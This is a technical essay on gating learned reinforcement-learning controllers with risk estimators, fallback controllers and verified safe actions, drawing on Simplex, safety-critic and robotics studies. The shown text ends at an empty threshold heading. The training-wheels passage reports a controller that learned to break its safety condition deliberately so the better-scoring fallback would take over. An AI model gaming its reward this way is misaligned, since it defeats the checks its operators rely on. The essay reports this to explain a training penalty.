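# Gating a learned controller in a live system: risk estimators and the reuse of verified safe actions

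## What the gate does and what it needs

A learned controller is a policy trained from data, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. At every control step, the controller proposes an action to a running system, such as how many servers to keep on, how much capacity a mobile cell gives to each service, or how to set the equipment in a power network. The system must stay within limits, called constraints, such as a maximum latency. Exceeding one is a violation. A gate sits between the controller and the system and decides at each step whether to pass on the controller's proposal or substitute a safer action.

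Operators want a gate because a good benchmark average can hide very poor performance under some conditions. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) searched for network conditions in which three learned controllers do badly although a conventional rule does well. In the worst conditions they found, the controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. One of the three, Sage, sets the sending rate of network connections. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, it delivered 94% less throughput than BBR, a widely used hand-written algorithm. These figures don't show how often a gate would have to act, because the search was built to find bad cases and lost throughput is not the same as a broken constraint.

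### One control step

The step begins with telemetry, the measurements a running system reports about itself, such as load, latency, queue length and temperature. Together they describe the system's state, s, but they are always slightly out of date. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that control programs in mobile networks act at sub-second intervals on telemetry that arrives late and already aggregated.

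From the state the controller computes a proposed action, a. A risk estimator, which is a model that maps the state and usually the proposed action to a score for a coming violation, then gives the pair a number, r(s, a). The gate compares this number with a threshold, τ, and applies one rule:

executed action = a if r(s, a) ≤ τ, and b(s) otherwise.

Here b(s) is the fallback, which the gate executes when it rejects a proposal. It can be a stored action, a simpler controller or a safe stop.

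Papers write the rule in several ways. *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (2023) writes it as a triple of risk estimator, threshold and backup action, with risk scaled from 0 to 1. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a discounted probability of violation, so later violations count for less, and its fallback is a second learned policy trained only to lower the risk. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) score the risk of every candidate action from recent history, discard those above the threshold, and execute the most valuable of the rest. If every action exceeds the threshold, their controller takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The rule therefore always selects an action, but in this case the action is unverified and may still be dangerous.

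All of this has to fit inside the control interval. In tests on simulated insulin dosing, the controller of Liu and colleagues needed 4.4 milliseconds per step, while a planner that tracks probabilities over the patient's hidden state needed 61.9. Both are fast enough when there is one decision every three minutes. In a network where decisions are due within a fraction of a second, the difference could determine which method an operator can use.

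The step ends with a log entry. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the state, the proposed action, the executed action, the risk, and whether the system acted on its own, on a corrected action or after human review. The operator has to add the outcome later, once it is known. If the log left out the proposed actions, a reader would credit the controller with the fallback's good decisions. Even a complete log can't show what a rejected proposal would have done, because the outcome it records is that of the executed action.

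### A server cluster as an example

The numbers in this example are invented. Every 10 seconds a controller sets the number of servers, n, for a load of L requests per second. The load spreads evenly, each server can handle 100 requests per second, and mean latency is 1/(100 − L/n) seconds, the textbook formula for a simple queue with random arrivals and random service times. The constraint is a mean latency of at most 50 milliseconds, so 100 − L/n must be at least 20 and each server may receive at most 80 requests per second. The 50-millisecond limit is realistic. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a paper on a learned controller that scales services at the edge of a network, sets a target of 20 milliseconds and counts anything above 50 as a violation.

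At a load of 1,200, fifteen servers put the cluster exactly on the limit. Sixteen give 75 requests per server and a latency of 40 milliseconds. Now suppose the controller, which earns reward for saving energy, proposes fourteen. Latency would rise to 70 milliseconds. A good estimator scores the proposal as risky, and the gate executes sixteen instead. (At twelve servers the formula breaks down: requests arrive as fast as the servers can clear them, and the queue grows without bound.)

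Whether an action is safe depends on the state. Running sixteen servers is safe at a load of 1,200 requests per second, with room for 80 more before the next decision. At 1,280 it is at the limit, and at 1,400 it produces a latency of 80 milliseconds. Anyone who stores an action therefore also has to store the conditions under which it is safe. The set of states in which the verification still holds is the action's validity range, which here is every load up to 1,280.

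The validity range can also change while the stored action stays the same. Suppose a software update slows each server to 90 requests per second. Sixteen servers at a load of 1,200 now give a latency of 67 milliseconds, and the range ends at 1,120. The load and server count haven't changed, so an estimator trained on last month's data with only those two inputs will still classify the action as safe. This difference between training conditions and current conditions is called distribution shift. It can make the estimator and the store of verified actions out of date at the same time.

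### Three strengths of "verified"

A verified action is one that someone has shown to respect the constraints in stated conditions. How they showed it matters a good deal.

The strongest form is a proof from a model. The algebra above is a small example, proving that the latency formula gives at most 50 milliseconds for every load and number of servers where L/n is at most 80. Tests can't cover every such case. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) make the same point about cars, whose possible behaviours are typically infinite in number, and specify that formal methods prove the correctness of models. After the software update in the example, the algebra is still valid but the model is wrong.

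Simulation is a less demanding way to check an action. An engineer runs the action in many simulated conditions and records the worst result. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) states that N independent random runs give confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that a new run has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being no worse than the worst so far. Establishing a probability of at least 99% with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 runs. The result holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the test conditions. It also applies only to the simulator until someone has measured how far the simulator departs from the real system, which the paper sets out to do.

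An action can also count as verified safe if it has a record of operation without violations. This evidence doesn't depend on a simulator, but it covers only the conditions that occurred. In the server example, 299 control steps last about 50 minutes, and the load may barely have changed in that time. The steps are also not independent draws, so the formula for simulated runs would greatly overstate the evidence for safety. A long record is stronger evidence. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes the flight controls of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller builds on control laws written for the Boeing 747 and in use for over 25 years.

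The order of strength is only rough, because a proof covers every state of a model, while a record covers a few states of the real system. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, sorts evidence into formal, statistical and empirical, and finds a similar trade-off. Formal guarantees do not cover what the model leaves out, and observed behaviour does not carry over to rare hazards. An operator would benefit from recording which kind of evidence supports each stored action, and from seeking more than one kind for actions the gate will use often.

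In some systems, "safe" has a looser meaning. The robot controller in *SafeLoop* (2026) stores earlier positions of the arm and returns to one when danger rises. It treats a position as a safe waypoint if the predicted risk there was below a threshold, and the paper states that this is not a formal certificate. Such an estimate is weaker than any of the three forms of verification. The same model is also used both to reject the proposal and to approve the replacement, so a single error in it can make both decisions wrong.

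### From Simplex to training wheels

The arrangement of controller, gate and fallback predates deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without stopping it. They had seen plants forgo improvements because the last code change had stopped production. With Simplex, a new, unproven controller could run the plant while a trusted safety controller stood ready to take over. They demonstrated it with a computer balancing an upright pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran.

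Sha later explained the principle with sorting. If engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one, they can run the fast one, check that its output is in order, which is easy, and use the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. A physical system rarely allows such a check on the command itself, so Simplex checks the state the command would lead to. The gate passes the command if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state, and rejects it otherwise.

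In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe what the check requires when the unproven controller is a neural network. Their example is a ground rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration d, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2d) to stop, so braking is a safe fallback only while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. For example, if the maximum deceleration is 5 metres per second squared, the rover needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The gate must switch to the fallback before the next action would take the system out of that region.

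In classic Simplex, the fallback then keeps control permanently. Neural Simplex returns control to the neural controller under a separate rule, and retrains that controller in the meantime. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of retraining on the upright pendulum. They trained some controllers on the replacement actions and others on the rejected proposals, marked with a penalty. Controllers trained on the replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test starts, while those trained on the penalised proposals never did. The result held for both learning algorithms tested. It comes from one small simulated system, but it is a good practical reason to keep proposals in the log.

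In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues applied the idea to server clusters and called it "training wheels". Their controller spread requests over ten servers of different speeds and kept learning while it ran. When the longest queue passed 100 requests, a simple fallback rule took over and sent each request to the shortest queue. They then changed the workload three times without warning, once by doubling the request rate. Each time, the controller drove the queues past the threshold, and the fallback kept the longest queue below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds while the controller adapted. They report that such changes led to collapse without the fallback.

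The shortest-queue rule is certain to drain the queues only while the cluster as a whole isn't overloaded, so even this fallback has a validity range. Training also had to penalize the controller whenever the fallback ran. Early in training, the simple rule earned more reward than the untrained policy, so a controller without the penalty learned to break the safety condition quickly so that the fallback would take over.

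In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still choose Simplex as the runtime layer in their plan for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups methods for keeping a learning controller safe by what they do to its actions. The safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 if action a is verified as safe in state s and 0 if not. Action replacement executes the controller's proposed action a when φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise substitutes a safe action, which need not resemble a. Action projection searches for the safe action closest to a. Action masking lets the controller choose only among safe actions.

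In the server example, the load is 1,200 and the controller proposes fourteen servers. Replacement might run a stored setting of sixteen or twenty, projection would run fifteen, and masking would have prevented the controller from choosing fourteen. Projection and masking require knowing the boundary of the safe set, or at least a good part of it. Replacement needs only one safe action per state, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a ready-made failsafe controller is the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the whole set. Replacement also did best on average across five learning algorithms in their experiments, but those used a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, so the ranking may not carry over to a cluster or a grid.

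Executing a stored verified action again is thus a form of action replacement. The name "safe-action replay" has no settled use in the literature. Useful search terms are action replacement, backup policy, recovery policy, fallback controller, shield, safety filter and runtime assurance, which overlap but are not synonyms. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines a shield as rejecting or substituting an unsafe command, a safety filter as changing a command as little as possible, and runtime assurance as monitoring a learned controller and switching to a trusted backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses the term filter-inactive set for the states in which the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. A larger set means a lower intervention rate, the share of control steps at which the gate replaces the proposal. The closest relative of a store of verified actions is probably the "safety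 buffer" of *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021), which keeps actions that once led out of danger and looks them up when a similar situation returns.

### A proved condition or a learned estimate

A proved switching condition needs a model of the system, because the gate must compute whether an action would take the system out of the recoverable region. The model may be simpler than reality, but Krasowski and colleagues say it must cover every disturbance and uncertainty that matters for safety. Without such a model, they write, the provably safe methods do not apply. Of the 47 works in their survey, six deal with power systems and only two with computing networks.

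Hè and colleagues consider verifying Sage intractable in practice, because one would have to model its neural network together with packet pacing in the Linux kernel, acknowledgement timing, queue growth and a changing link, over hundreds of round trips. A learned estimator avoids this problem because it needs only records of states, actions and what followed. From these it can learn patterns that no engineer has written down.

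A gate that uses a learned estimator loses the safety guarantee. As long as the model holds, the safety function φ never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. A learned estimator makes both kinds of error, and even a perfect fallback doesn't help at a step where the gate fails to call it. Krasowski and colleagues class methods that estimate an action's probability of safety as probabilistic, and warn that some unsafe actions will get through. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream. A gate can likewise fail with its controller if both read the same broken latency sensor.

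Mao and colleagues made this objection to learned switching in 2019. They argued that a neural network is too unpredictable to guarantee recovery, and used queue length instead. Their argument is fair where a simple measurement can detect danger in time. But a queue threshold is based only on the system's state, not on the proposed action, so it triggers only after the queue has grown. An estimator that also scores the proposed action can, if accurate, block the decision that would have made the queue grow. For a cluster, it seems sensible to run both, with the queue limit as a backstop for what the estimator misses.

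*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a different design for power distribution. A score learned from data estimates how uncertain the controller is and determines when the system switches to a fallback. The fallback is an optimiser that enforces the network's modelled constraints for the coming step. If the score is too low when the fallback is needed, the system will not run the optimiser.

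## Training a risk estimator from telemetry

A risk estimator learns from a log of past control steps. Before training, an engineer has to choose what the score should predict and which measurements the estimator receives, then turn the log into labeled examples. A poor choice can produce an estimator that fits its training data well but still lets dangerous actions through.

### What the score should predict

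The simplest target is the cost at the next step, which is 1 if the next reading breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. It is easy to label, and it works where an action takes full effect within one step. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that this target is often inadequate because some actions affect the system long afterwards, and a controller may be unable to leave a bad state in a single step. The paper gives the example of a racing car that can slow down and avoid an obstacle if it starts 20 steps ahead. A check that looks only one step ahead would warn 19 steps too late.

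The server cluster from the previous section has the same problem if servers stop immediately but take 20 seconds, or two control steps, to start. (This delay is invented, like the other numbers in the example.) Switching a server off can cause no violation at the next reading but cause one at the reading after that, when the load has grown and a replacement isn't ready.

A target that looks further ahead is the probability of at least one violation within the next H steps. The label is 1 if any of the next H readings breaks the constraint. H should be long enough for the fallback to take effect before the violation, but making it longer doesn't always help. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained such an estimator for a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it with stronger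 pushes on flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. Longer horizons helped to detect falls early, but at 50 steps the estimator was harder to train and more prone to false alarms, and results tended to get worse as the pushes grew stronger.

This target is an ordinary probability, so an engineer can check it by counting. Among actions with a score of 0.2, about one in five should be followed by a violation within H steps. The target's weakness is its hard cutoff, because a violation at step H counts fully and one a step later doesn't count at all. Ju and colleagues soften the cutoff by giving rows less weight the farther away the violation is, but the score then no longer equals the probability of a violation. If half the runs from some state end in a violation, and the rows from those runs have a weight of 0.5 while the others have a weight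 of 1, the best-fitting score is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 0.33 instead of 0.5.

The third target, discounted future risk, has no edge. Let T be the number of steps until the first violation, with T = 0 if the system is in violation now. The score is the average of g^T, where the discount g lies between 0 and 1, and a run without any violation counts as 0. Now let c be 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 if not. If c = 1, the score is 1. If c = 0, the first violation is one step farther away than it will be from the next state, so the score is g times the average score of the next state. A single line covers both cases:

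Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · g · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action executed there, and E is the average over both. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a neural network on this recursion. For each logged step, they compute the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, then adjust the network so that its score moves closer to the result. This method can use a run's data before the run ends, but an error in the score of one state spreads to the states before it.

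When g is below 1, the result gives later violations less weight, so it isn't the probability of failure that Srinivasan and colleagues describe. With g = 0.9, a certain violation six steps ahead gives 0.9^6, or 0.53, and so does a 59% chance of a violation at the next step with no danger afterwards. In the cluster, there is a minute to act in the first case but only ten seconds in the second.

Setting g to 1 would make the score the true probability of ever breaking the constraint, but that is nearly useless in a system that runs continuously. If each ten-second step has a 0.1% chance of a violation, a violation within a day is almost certain, and every action scores close to 1. The discount therefore serves the same purpose as H. The score equals the probability that a violation occurs before a random timer stops, where the timer has a 1 − g chance of stopping at each step. With g = 0.9,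 the timer runs for ten steps on average.

The discount g and the threshold together determine how far ahead the gate reacts. A violation that is certain to occur k steps away scores g^k. With a threshold of 0.1, the gate reacts up to 21 steps ahead if g is 0.9, and up to 229 steps ahead if g is 0.99. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version: if the discounted cost is at most ε · g^T, the expected cost at each step within the next T steps is at most ε. They leave out the factor (1 − c) and add up all future costs, so their score can exceed 1. When g is 0.9, for example, a system that stays in violation forever scores 10. It is therefore worth checking which score a paper's threshold applies to before using it.

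Safety usually requires looking less far ahead than the task does. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) tried several discount factors on a simulated navigation task and got the best results with 0.75 for risk and 0.95 for reward. With a risk discount of 0.75 and their threshold of 0.30, a violation that is certain to happen triggers the gate four steps ahead but not five.

The average over a′ also depends on which policy chooses the later actions, since they affect the risk of the current one. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that logs from early training, when the policy still acts poorly, make the estimator too pessimistic, because a cautious action looks dangerous if reckless ones followed it. They therefore train the estimator on data from a policy whose actions the estimator already restricts.

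A risk estimator is most useful to a gate when it predicts whether a violation will follow if the system executes a given action once and uses the fallback from then on. To label data for this, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, simulate one random action of a robot arm, let a backup policy take over for 20 steps, and record whether the arm hits anything. The resulting estimate is a statistical counterpart of the recoverable region in Simplex. A practical advantage is that the labels stay valid when the main controller changes.

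### Which measurements to include

A single reading is often not enough to determine the system's state. A load of 1,200 requests per second is more worrying if the load one minute earlier was 1,000 than if it was 1,400. The estimator therefore also needs recent values, or a trend computed from them.

The estimator also needs the recent actions. In the glucose study, Liu and colleagues give their estimator the glucose readings and insulin doses from the last eight steps, or 24 minutes. Two patients with the same reading can face very different risks if one has just had a dose that hasn't acted yet. In the cluster, the equivalent is a server that the controller has ordered but that hasn't started, so the count of running servers doesn't include it.

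Results in that study changed little when the window was slightly longer or shorter. The mathematical analysis assumes that the influence of older history shrinks exponentially as the window grows. This assumption is plausible for insulin, but less so for a cluster where memory leaks build up over days or demand follows a weekly cycle. Time since restart and time of the week would be easy to add as inputs there.

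Each input should be the value the gate had when it made its decision. If the log records a late reading under the time it was measured instead of the time it arrived, the estimator trains on information that it won't have in operation. Readings that are stale or false at run time are a separate problem, part of keeping the gate valid. Inputs that concern only the task can be left out. Kiemel and colleagues left the arm's target out of their risk estimator's inputs, so they could use the same estimator for reaching and for throwing balls into hoops.

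The most important choice is whether to include the proposed action in the estimator's inputs. At a load of 1,200, a state-only estimator returns the same score whether the controller proposes fourteen servers or twenty. The gate therefore can't use the score to determine whether the proposal causes the danger or would remove it, or to choose between replacements. Once the score passes the threshold, the gate has to reject every proposal, good or bad.

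Kiemel and colleagues found that scoring the current state alone tended to trigger the backup too late, when the arm was already in a risky position. They tried two alternatives: adding the proposed action to the inputs, and computing the state that the action would lead to and scoring that state. With random actions and a good forecast of the obstacles, scoring the next state gave the longest time between collisions at any given intervention rate. When they trained the arm to reach targets, however, scoring the next state was clearly better in only one of three environments.

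The computed next state and the forecast can both be wrong. In a cluster, the action determines the number of servers, but the load has to be forecast. Ju and colleagues point out that a wrong model of the next state can push a correction in the wrong direction. They found that an estimator that takes the action as an input performed better when conditions changed.

Predicting the next state can also be too slow. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot arm that uses camera images and a large neural model to predict what comes next. Predicting and scoring the outcomes of 30 candidate actions took 115 milliseconds, and 50 candidates exceeded the graphics card's memory. An estimator scored 7,600 actions directly in under 10 milliseconds.

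An estimator that takes the action as an input may still use it incorrectly. Suppose the old controller always ran more servers when the load was high, and most violations happened at high load. Large server counts then coincide with violations in the log, and an estimator with too few measurements of the load may score adding servers as dangerous. A simple test is to hold the state fixed, vary the action, and check whether the scores move in the right direction. The better fix is to train on data in which different actions occur in the same state, which is why Kiemel and colleagues start every simulated run with a random action.

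### From a log to training rows

The invented log below shows six steps of the cluster, with each target computed for the executed action. Latency must not exceed 50 milliseconds. Servers stop immediately but take two steps to start.

| Step | Load | Servers running | Latency (ms) | Proposed | Executed | Violation at next reading | Violation within two readings | Discounted score (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
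| 1 | 1,200 | 16 | 40 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 16 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1,230 | 15 | 56 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 15 | 63 | 17 | 17 | 0 | unknown | 1 |
| 6 | 1,260 | 17 | 39 | 17 | 17 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

At step 1 the gate replaced the proposed fourteen servers with sixteen, and nothing went wrong. The correct training row pairs sixteen with a label of 0. Pairing fourteen with 0 would teach the estimator that fourteen servers are safe at this load, even though the latency formula gives 70 milliseconds for fourteen. The better the gate worked, the more such false rows the log would contain.

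The executed action can also differ from a command that the gate accepts. The robot in *Bresa* may stop partway through a movement when the risk rises. *Bresa* stores the distance the arm moved, not the distance the controller requested, and reports that this worked better in preliminary tests. For a cluster, the log should record the number of servers that started, which may be lower than the number ordered.

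At step 2, going from sixteen servers to fifteen looks safe at the next reading, but the load then rises and the constraint is violated one reading later. With sixteen servers, latency would have stayed at 47 milliseconds or less. Only the targets that cover more than the next reading link the violation to the decision that caused it.

A long outlook can also assign risk to the wrong decision. Running sixteen servers at step 1 was a sound choice, but its discounted score is 0.73 because the controller made a mistake one step later. To estimate the risk of "this action, then the fallback", an engineer can apply the recursion with a′ set to the action the fallback would have chosen in the next state, instead of the one in the log. If the fallback is a fixed rule, that action is easy to compute afterwards, but the estimator still needs some data on the outcomes of the fallback's actions.

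The unknown labels at the end must stay unknown until the readings arrive. Filling them with 0 would do the most harm if the log ended in a crash, because the missing outcomes are then probably violations. Steps 2 to 4 belong to a single incident, so if some of these rows are in the training data and others in the test data, the test results will overstate the estimator's performance. Splitting the log by incident or by week avoids this.

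In a well-run system, violations are rare. If one row in 1,000 precedes a violation, an estimator that always predicts "safe" is right 99.9% of the time without detecting any violations. The usual remedy is to train on data with a larger share of violations. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani discard safe rows until violations make up at least 5% of the data, because the estimator otherwise has too few examples of them. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe rows separately and draw a fixed share from each. They do this because violations become rarer as the controller improves, and an estimator trained mainly on recent data would get worse at predicting the earlier failures.

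Enriching the training data with violations inflates the estimator's score. For the H-step target, if safe rows were dropped at random, the true odds of a violation are the predicted odds multiplied by the odds in the full log and divided by the odds in the training data. For example, if violations make up 0.5% of the log and 5% of the training rows, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 4%. Calibration, which makes predicted risk agree with observed frequency, has to correct for this inflation.

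When the constraint limits a measured quantity, the estimator can also learn from near misses, which a yes-or-no label does not distinguish from readings well within the limit. The label can instead be the smallest margin below the limit over the next few readings, with a negative value if the limit is exceeded. In the table, step 1 gets 0 because latency reaches the limit of 50 milliseconds exactly two readings later, and step 2 gets −6 because latency goes 6 milliseconds over.

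Nakamura and colleagues had only yes-or-no labels, because people judged from images whether a failure had occurred. A score trained on these labels jumped at the boundary between safe and failed states and gave most actions similar values until just before a failure. The researchers penalised steep changes during training, which cut the score's largest single-step jump in a simulated driving task from 1.2 to 0.17. The score still separated safe from failed states as well as before. An operator with latency figures gets much of this benefit without the penalty.

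### Proposals whose outcome nobody saw

Even when executed actions are labeled correctly, the telemetry lacks outcomes for rejected proposals. These are the proposals that the estimator scored as dangerous, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample, and if the gate rejects a harmless action, no later row will correct the mistake. Retraining can cause the opposite error, because a new estimator trained only on data from the gated system has few bad outcomes to learn from and may start to accept proposals that the previous one rightly rejected.

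Nakamura and colleagues make a closely related argument about estimators trained with a safety policy. The training data usually consists mostly of the safety policy's own actions, so the estimator becomes good at predicting how far that policy stays from failure. The data contains few of the task policy's actions, which the estimator has to evaluate in operation. In their example, a robot arm must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A safety policy may never grasp the bag, so its data contains little about the effect of dragging the bag along the table.

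One remedy is to take half the training runs from the safety policy and half from the task policy. In one experiment, the arm started with the bag in its gripper and was commanded to make a diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets when nothing intervened. When the estimator was trained without the task policy's runs, the filter produced erratic movements and the sweets spilled in 20% of trials, more often than with mixed data.

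The experiment is small. This filter also searches through many actions for a safe one close to the proposal, so it encounters more unfamiliar actions than a gate that only accepts or replaces the proposal. The argument still applies to the simpler gate, since every proposal comes from the task policy. *Bresa* reports a similar effect from a different cause. Its risk check runs during a movement, so it scores mostly small actions. The estimator was poor when first trained on actions of all sizes alike, and the designers had to add more small ones to the training data.

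Mixing in the task policy's data is compatible with the warning from Srinivasan and colleagues that mixed data makes an estimator pessimistic, because the two points concern different parts of the recursion. The first action, a, should vary widely, because the gate will have to score many kinds of proposal. The later actions, starting with a′, should come from whatever will control the system afterwards. Kiemel and colleagues' labelling meets both requirements by using a random action first and the backup policy after it.

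It also relies on a simulator, as does the mixed training of Nakamura and colleagues, who ran both policies inside a learned model of the robot's surroundings. For a live cluster or network, replaying rejected proposals in a simulator is probably the best source of the missing outcomes, as long as the simulated rows are labeled. A test system can execute some of the proposals for real. On the live system, an operator could let through a small random share of borderline proposals, but only where the fallback can still recover from a bad result.

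Labelling every rejected proposal as a violation is the easiest option but also the most dangerous. In Neural Simplex, controllers learned well from rejected proposals marked with a penalty, but a model-based check had rejected those proposals. When a learned estimator rejects the proposals, the new labels repeat the old estimator's predictions, so its errors become part of the training data.

### Safety critics since 2020

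Researchers call an estimator trained on the recursion a safety critic, after the "critic" in reinforcement learning that predicts future reward. The idea predates the name, and Srinivasan and colleagues credit Hans and colleagues with proposing in 2008 to control a plant by reinforcement learning while learning a safety function from data. The proposal also included a backup policy to bring the plant back from critical states.

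Their own method, SQRL, has two phases. In the first, a controller practises where failures do no harm, and the critic learns from them. The controller tries actions with a risk just below the threshold to learn where the boundary lies. In the second phase, the controller learns a harder task while the critic blocks actions with a risk above the threshold. During this phase, a simulated four-legged robot learning a faster gait fell in about 5% of runs with the critic and roughly three times as often without it. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the critic led to the fewest drops, but a standard learner without it turned the cube better.

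Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk limit. The proof assumes, among other things, that the critic is exactly right and that its training data covers every state and action that occurs later. The log of a gated system won't meet the second assumption, partly because the gate rejects some proposals.

SQRL had no separate fallback policy. When no action passed its risk check, it took the least risky one it could find. Recovery RL, from the same year, added a second policy for emergencies. It trained its critic on earlier data before the task began and kept updating it during the task. In their comparison of safe learning methods, Zhang and colleagues say that the recovery policy tends to be too cautious and that the two policies can conflict, which leaves the system stuck near the edge of the safe region. Kiemel and colleagues note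 that the recovery policy also depends on the current task policy. They train their backup policy separately and reuse it for other tasks.

### A test on glucose control and navigation

The method of Liu and colleagues uses the risk score twice. Besides discarding actions with a score above 0.25, it adjusts how the controller values the remaining ones. Five separately trained models estimate the long-term reward of each action. If ρ is the predicted risk, the controller uses

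value = (1 − ρ) · highest estimate + ρ · lowest estimate,

so a risky action has to look good even to the most pessimistic model.

They trained it for one simulated month on virtual diabetes patients and tested it over the following 14 days, with ten patients. Adult patients spent 82.0% of the time in the healthy glucose range, compared with 77.3% under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with no gate, and 74.4% under the slower planner mentioned earlier. For adolescents, the figures were 71.6%, 65.7% and 56.9%, respectively.

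The results are less favourable for dangerously low glucose, the event that defines risk in the paper's mathematical analysis. Adults spent 4.2% of the time below the lower limit with the gate and 2.2% with plain PPO. Their gain in the healthy range came from fewer high readings, which fell from 20.5% of the time to 13.8%. Differences between patients were large, so the increase in low readings may partly be chance, but the adult results don't show that the gate prevented low glucose, the most important violation. For adolescents, time below the limit fell from 13.8% to 11.2%.

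In two simulated navigation tasks where a robot has to avoid hazards, the gate reduced the safety cost by 66% and 62% compared with PPO, but it also reduced the reward by 53% and 57%. Some competing methods had much lower safety costs than the gate, though in one of the tasks the robot hardly moved towards the goal when using them.

Liu and colleagues also checked the estimator itself. Its scores had a correlation of 0.998 with a risk value computed afterwards, and the two fell on the same side of the threshold in 98% of steps. This comparison is easier than it looks, because the later value uses the controller's own risk formula and only replaces the predicted glucose response at the next step with the real one. It therefore tests a three-minute glucose forecast, and Liu and colleagues say that it isn't an independent clinical measure.

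The predicted risk was above 0.25 in nearly half of the steps in this check, far more than the share of time adults spent outside the healthy range. The score probably doesn't represent how often any violation occurs, and an operator couldn't read it that way. A stricter test would compare the score with whether low glucose followed within, say, the next hour.

### Simulating every proposal or learning the risk

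If a good simulator is available, the gate could simulate each proposed action before executing it instead of using a learned estimator. Kiemel and colleagues tried both approaches on the robot arm in three simulated settings. In the first, objects orbit the arm in a fixed pattern. In the second, someone throws balls at it from random directions, and in the third, a person reaches for random targets beside it. With random actions and no gate, the arm hit something after about three seconds.

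The simulating gate tries out the proposed action followed by a stretch of the backup policy. If the arm collides in the simulation, the gate executes the backup policy's action instead. The table shows the average time until a collision when actions are random, and the computing time as a percentage of real time, which can't exceed 100% if the gate is to keep up.

| Setting | Time to collision, simulating 0.5 s ahead | Time to collision, simulating 2 s ahead | Computing time, simulating 2 s ahead | Computing time, learned estimator |
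|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 170 s | over 2,000 s | 235% | 8.7% |
| Thrown balls | 64 s | 160 s | 239% | 10.7% |
| Reaching person | 63 s | 72 s | 474% | 18.5% |

Where the future is predictable, simulation works extremely well if it looks far enough ahead. But it is too slow, since simulating even half a second took longer than real time on the desktop processor used in the tests. The learned estimator, trained on two-second simulations run in advance, cut computing time by a factor of more than 20, and looking farther ahead would not make it slower.

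Randomness makes the simulation less reliable, because a single run shows only one possible future and the real ball or hand may move differently. Making the person's movements predictable raised the time to collision from 72 seconds to more than 2,000. With thrown balls, looking three seconds ahead instead of two reduced it from 160 seconds to 116. A learned estimator can do better in principle, because it trains on many runs and can return a probability such as 0.3, while a single simulation gives only a yes or no.

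Kiemel and colleagues conclude that simulation gives the best results in predictable settings and that a learned estimator adds a source of mistakes. When a learned estimator scored the proposed actions, an arm trained to reach targets went 423 seconds between collisions among the orbiting objects, and the gate replaced 9% of its actions. With the simulating gate, the arm went over 2,000 seconds between collisions, and 7.5% of its actions were replaced. That arm's controller was random rather than trained, so the difference doesn't measure the estimator's errors alone.

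Demand on clusters and networks is partly random, so they resemble the settings with thrown balls and a reaching person more than the one with orbiting objects. For them, it seems sensible to simulate in advance and deploy the learned estimator. If the control interval is long enough, the gate can still simulate the few proposals whose scores are close to the threshold.

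## Setting the threshold

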